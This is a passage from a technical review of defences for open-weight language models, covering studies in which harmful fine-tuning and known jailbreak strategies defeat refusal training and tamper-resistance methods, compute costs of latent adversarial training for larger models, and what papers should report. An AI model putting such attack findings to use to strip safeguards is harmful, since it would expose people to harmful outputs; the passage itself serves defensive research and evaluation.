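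For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues searched over 40 attack configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered MMLU-Pro scores by no more than 10%. At least one attack succeeded against each of the 21 models, including Llama-3 models defended by TAR and by latent adversarial training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, used well-known jailbreak strategies, without any fine-tuning, to raise the attack success rate against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Both papers study refusal, which leaves the knowledge in the model, so neither measures how well unlearning resists attacks.

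### Larger models

The main paired comparisons all come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation, and Li, Zhang and colleagues leave larger models to future work. Hossain and colleagues ran preliminary attacks on two larger, undefended models. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83. The larger models were evidently no harder to attack in this way, but the experiment does not measure how much capability they would lose, or how much extra compute they would need, if trained with a latent adversary.

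The relative compute is the easiest figure to predict for a larger model. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, so six attack steps at layer 4 would make a training step take 2.9 times the compute of an ordinary one, compared with 2.75 times in a 32-layer model. The 15-run search for settings, estimated earlier at 8 GPU-hours, would take about 75 GPU-hours with the same amount of text per run.

The effect on ability is much harder to predict, because the adversary's settings may not transfer to a larger model. Layer 4 is 13% of the way through a 32-layer model but 5% of the way through an 80-layer one. Llama-3-70B also has 8,192 activations per token instead of 4,096, so a limit of 0.1 on each entry allows a perturbation of length up to 9.1 instead of 6.4. A developer would have to tune the adversary again before measuring its effect on ability.

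### What a paper should report

None of the four main papers gives enough detail to reproduce its adversary exactly.

| | Sheshadri and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Li, Zhang and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation layer | Just before RMU's layer | 4 | 10 (7B model), 4 (2B model) | Not stated |
| Size of the norm budget | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
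| Attack steps | Not stated | 6 | 4 | Not stated |
| Repetition | Three seeds | Ten people, one model each | Three evaluations on TOFU and MUSE | Eight checkpoints of one run |
| Passes | For refusal training only | Not stated | Not stated | For the attacks only |

*Details published for training with a latent adversary. For Sheshadri and colleagues, the layer and seeds are those of the RMU experiment.*

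A paper should state the norm budget per token, the type of norm, and the typical magnitude of the activations at the perturbed layer. It should also give the number and size of the attack steps. For compute, it is useful to report the number of forward and backward passes per update, the layers they cross, and whether the backward passes compute weight gradients. A measured running time for the same method without the adversary would allow a direct check.

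Papers should report how many runs were tried for each version, the ranges searched, and the data used to choose between settings. The baseline should get as many runs as the adversarial version. Publishing the scores of the rejected settings would let readers compare general ability between models that have forgotten the same amount, which is rarely possible with only one final model of each version.

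Three seeds are too few to reliably detect losses of about one point. If MMLU scores vary between runs as much as AGIEval scores did in Sheshadri and colleagues' RMU experiment, a study would need about eight runs of each version to detect a true loss of 1.2 points four times out of five. Releasing the models' answers to every question would let readers calculate the paired standard error.

For robustness, Qi and colleagues recommend stating precisely which attacks a defence should withstand. Papers should report the worst result over several attack seeds as well as the average. *TamperTest*, a framework for comparing resistance to fine-tuning, measures safety and ability throughout the attack instead of only before and after it. These measurements can distinguish a model that resists relearning from one that breaks down as soon as fine-tuning begins.
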